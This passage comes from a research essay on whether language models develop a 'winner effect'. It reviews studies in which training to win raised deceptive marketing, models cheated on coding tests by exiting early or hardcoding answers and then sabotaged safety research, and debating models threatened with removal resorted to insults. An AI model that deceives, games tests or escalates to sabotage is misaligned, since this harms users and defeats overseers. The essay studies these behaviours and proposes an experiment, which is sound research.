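Dishonesty increased in five of the six comparisons, mostly from a low level. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look closer than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different versions of the training.

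Dishonesty does not seem to be the main reason the trained models won. Llama's posts won more often after training even though they contained less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's pitches won only 50.1% of the time, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of that increase may be a side effect of further training on the model's own writing. El and Zou could check this by training another copy on messages chosen at random.

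The experiment supports the second premise, since training on winning messages generally made the models win more. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But this is not evidence of a winner effect, because both competing messages came from the same model, so there were no winning and losing models to compare. El and Zou measured persuasion and honesty, and the models had no choice about whether to compete.

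Training a model to win doesn't always make it less honest. *RLRF* (2025) describes an agent trained on a search engine's ranking feedback to rewrite documents so that they ranked higher. Its documents outranked those of agents without this training and stayed more faithful to the originals. An agent may have less opportunity to make things up when a ranking system favours relevant text than when its audience can't check what it reads.

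### Does learning stop once the agent expects to win?

As in the animal models, reinforcement slows once an agent expects its reward. An agent that already sells to every customer learns nothing more from another sale, so its behaviour should stop escalating.

This limit disappears if the reward depends on beating an opponent that keeps improving. An agent that trains against copies of itself wins about half its contests however good it becomes. If a win earns 1 point and a loss earns nothing, each win still earns 0.5 more than the agent expected. El and Zou's method had the same property. One of a model's two messages usually beat the other even if both were excellent, so training still had a winner to reinforce. Rewarding relative success can therefore keep an agent escalating long after it has become good at the task, even if its designers never gave it a status motive.

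### Winning after training has ended

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. While they are fixed, a win cannot reinforce anything in the model. It can affect the next contest only through the text the model is given, called its context, or through a memory saved from earlier sessions.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how six models with fixed weights responded to recent wins and losses. The models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of each bet. When the models could choose their bet sizes, the recorded share of the balance that they bet rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss.

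These figures don't show that winning made the models bolder, because the researchers counted every fall in the share as zero. If a model raised its share by 56% after half of its wins and cut it by 56% after the other half, the researchers would record an average rise of 28%, even though the average change was zero.

The comparison between wins and losses also depends on the unit. For example, a model might bet $20 of its $100 and then change the share it bets by the recorded averages.

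| | New balance | New share | New bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a win | $140 | 25.6% | $36 |
| After a loss | $80 | 31.6% | $25 |

The share rises more after the loss, but the bet in dollars rises more after the win.

The evidence that losses changed how the models played is stronger. When one Llama model chose a bet once and had to keep it, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose a new bet each round under the same limit, it went bankrupt in 85%. In a related investment game, models asked to set their own profit goal raised it during almost half of the games, compared with 11–17% of games without that request. This measure combines increases after wins with increases after losses, so we can't tell from it whether the models were escalating after success.

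These results show that a model can respond to what has just happened without any change to its weights. None of them is a winner effect, because chance decided every outcome and there was no opponent. A win also gave the model more money to bet.

Models can also become more confident without winning anything. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that debating models' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 73% at the start of a debate to 83% by the end. These estimates were too high, since the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. Confidence still rose from 50% to 57% in debates between copies of the same model that had been told their chances were equal. A researcher who measured confidence before and after a victory could therefore find an increase that the victory didn't cause.

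Losers can learn from a contest too. Unlike a fish beaten by a larger rival, a losing language model can copy what won. In *RLRF*, the trained agent's advantage had shrunk by the thirtieth round, as its rivals improved and all the agents moved towards similar documents. *CSP* (2025) found that wins in such ranking contests were more evenly shared among language models than among people. The best models won 1.4 times as often as they would have if wins were shared equally, compared with 2.62 times for the best people. Similar ability among the models could explain much of this difference, so the result doesn't rule out a small winner effect.

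### How far does learned behaviour spread?

Mice that had won for ten days attacked strangers quickly, but a language model might learn to be aggressive in only one kind of contest. The best evidence that rewarded misconduct can spread comes from experiments on reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the intended task.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a different model in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code.

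By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including one in which an AI trading assistant could expand its own programme by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version of the problems that prevented cheating did not show the same increase in misconduct.

The spread depended on how the researchers presented the cheating. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

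Jose and Stastny then tried to teach this message in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to approve of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

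The experiments with cheating models bear on the third premise because they show that rewarded behaviour can spread well beyond the task that brought the reward. They also suggest that the spread depends on what a model associates with the behaviour. A model might keep ruthless tactics to games if it learned them in something presented as a game, but become ruthless elsewhere if it learned them as rule-breaking. These experiments do not show a winner effect, because the models had no rival to beat.

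Other experiments also show the spread is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models given identical final training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier. The same series of rewarded wins might therefore make one model aggressive in general and have little effect on another.

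Good behaviour learned in training can also fail to carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied invented situations in which a model could reach its goal unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival AI's work. They trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that did not take such opportunities. This reduced misconduct in similar situations only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But training on situations so similar to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

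Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well on the original test with much less data, and it also improved the audit results. Even so, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' tests and Lindsey's comment both concern whether ethical behaviour spreads. There is little reason to expect competitive behaviour to spread more reliably, though neither source provides evidence about the effect of winning.

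Restraint learned through reward has spread widely in at least one experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to beneficial traits and compared it with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, but three showed a significant decline. When the researchers rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, the model also improved on 17 evaluations outside health.

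These results suggest that the third premise could be true. But the experiments did not test whether a model trained to win would enter a contest it could have avoided, so that part of the premise has little direct support in language models.

### Status-seeking in human writing

A language model did not evolve to want status, but it learned from text written by people who did. Anthropic argues that AI assistants appear to behave like humans by default, without developers having to work at it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suggest that when safety training has gaps, a model falls back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including stories about AI.

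*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested whether models respond to human signs of rank. Two copies of the same small model rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. Barkett labelled one copy a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee. The junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior copy in 24%. The copies were equally capable, so the difference came from the labels.

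The labels mattered less when the models differed in ability. When Barkett gave the senior title to the weaker of two models, both deferred about 75% of the time.

Barkett warns that AI systems might come to seek status, but the experiment measured deference. The models could not choose a higher rank or give anything up to get one. People often defer to experts because experts tend to be right, and a model could have learned this pattern from human writing without valuing rank.

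This kind of learning could also produce something that looks like a winner effect. Writers often describe winners as confident and losers as discouraged, so a model told that it has just won might act like a winner in a story, even without a status motive or reinforcement from its own victories. If it then won more often against a new opponent, it would meet the strict definition of the winner effect, but the cause would be imitation.

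### A direct test

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) came close to running a randomised experiment on winning. They had language models debate and told them that losers would be removed from the platform. On one set of persuasive topics, this threat raised the average score for competitive behaviour, such as boasting and insults, from 0.27 to 1.18. Instructions alone can therefore make a model escalate, so an experiment on winning must give winners and losers the same instructions.

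After the debates, the researchers told each of four models once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked it to explain why. They conclude that winners tended to credit their own performance, while losers more often blamed competitive tactics. But on average, the models gave performance as the reason for 80% of wins and 78% of losses, and only two of the four showed this pattern. Claude Opus 4 gave up its victory in 19% of cases. The models did not compete again after hearing the result, so the experiment could not detect a winner effect.

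A direct test could extend this design.

1. **Assign the result.** The researcher gives many copies of one model the record of the same debate. A random third learn that they won, a third that they lost, and a third get no verdict. A further group has no debate at all.
2. **Offer a choice.** Each copy can take 5 points for a task it does alone, or enter a contest that pays 10 for a win and nothing for a loss. With an even chance of winning, both options are worth 5 points on average.
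3. **Stage a new contest.** Every copy then meets an unfamiliar opponent of equal ability, whatever it chose. If only the willing copies competed, the comparison would favour groups in which just the most capable copies volunteered.
4. **Measure the outcomes separately.** Judges who don't know the first verdict decide who won and count insults and threats.

Comparing the group without a verdict to the baseline group, which has no debate, would show the effect of having debated. The three groups that receive the debate record would differ only in the verdict.

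A preference for contests might still have several causes. A copy that thinks its chance of winning has risen to 70% would expect 7 points from the contest, so it would have good reason to enter even if it did not enjoy competing. In a second version, a coin toss could decide the contest. Thinking itself more skilled would then give the copy no reason to enter, so if it still became more willing to compete, that would suggest reinforcement, imitation or unjustified optimism about luck.

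To find out whether a win acts through context or through training, the researcher would need four versions of the experiment.

| | Copy keeps the record of the first contest | Researcher erases the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | Any effect comes from the context | No effect should appear |
| Training continues | Context and training may both contribute | Any effect comes from training |

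The versions with training need a different way to arrange the wins. Many training methods, including the one Jose and Stastny used, strengthen the attempts that earned more reward than other attempts at the same task. If every attempt wins and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing. The researcher should instead assign some copies to opponents that often give way under pressure, and others to opponents that never do. Pressing would then bring more reward for the first group, and the researcher could test whether those copies also press against unfamiliar opponents.

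To detect an increase in the win rate from 50% to 67%, close to the average in animals, the researcher would need about 130 contests in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting an increase to 55% would take about 1,600 in each group. The results would apply only to the model tested, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with several models. The statistical method that Gee and colleagues developed for online chess works with any data on repeated contests, so it could then estimate the effect for each model.

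Testing whether an agent is imitating human winners requires a separate control. The researcher could tell some copies the result in ordinary words and give others a neutral code that they know affects their points. If copies became more competitive only when told "you won", imitation would be the likely cause. To test for a status motive, the researcher could let the same copies give up some points they had already earned for a higher place on a list that nobody else would see and that brought no points.
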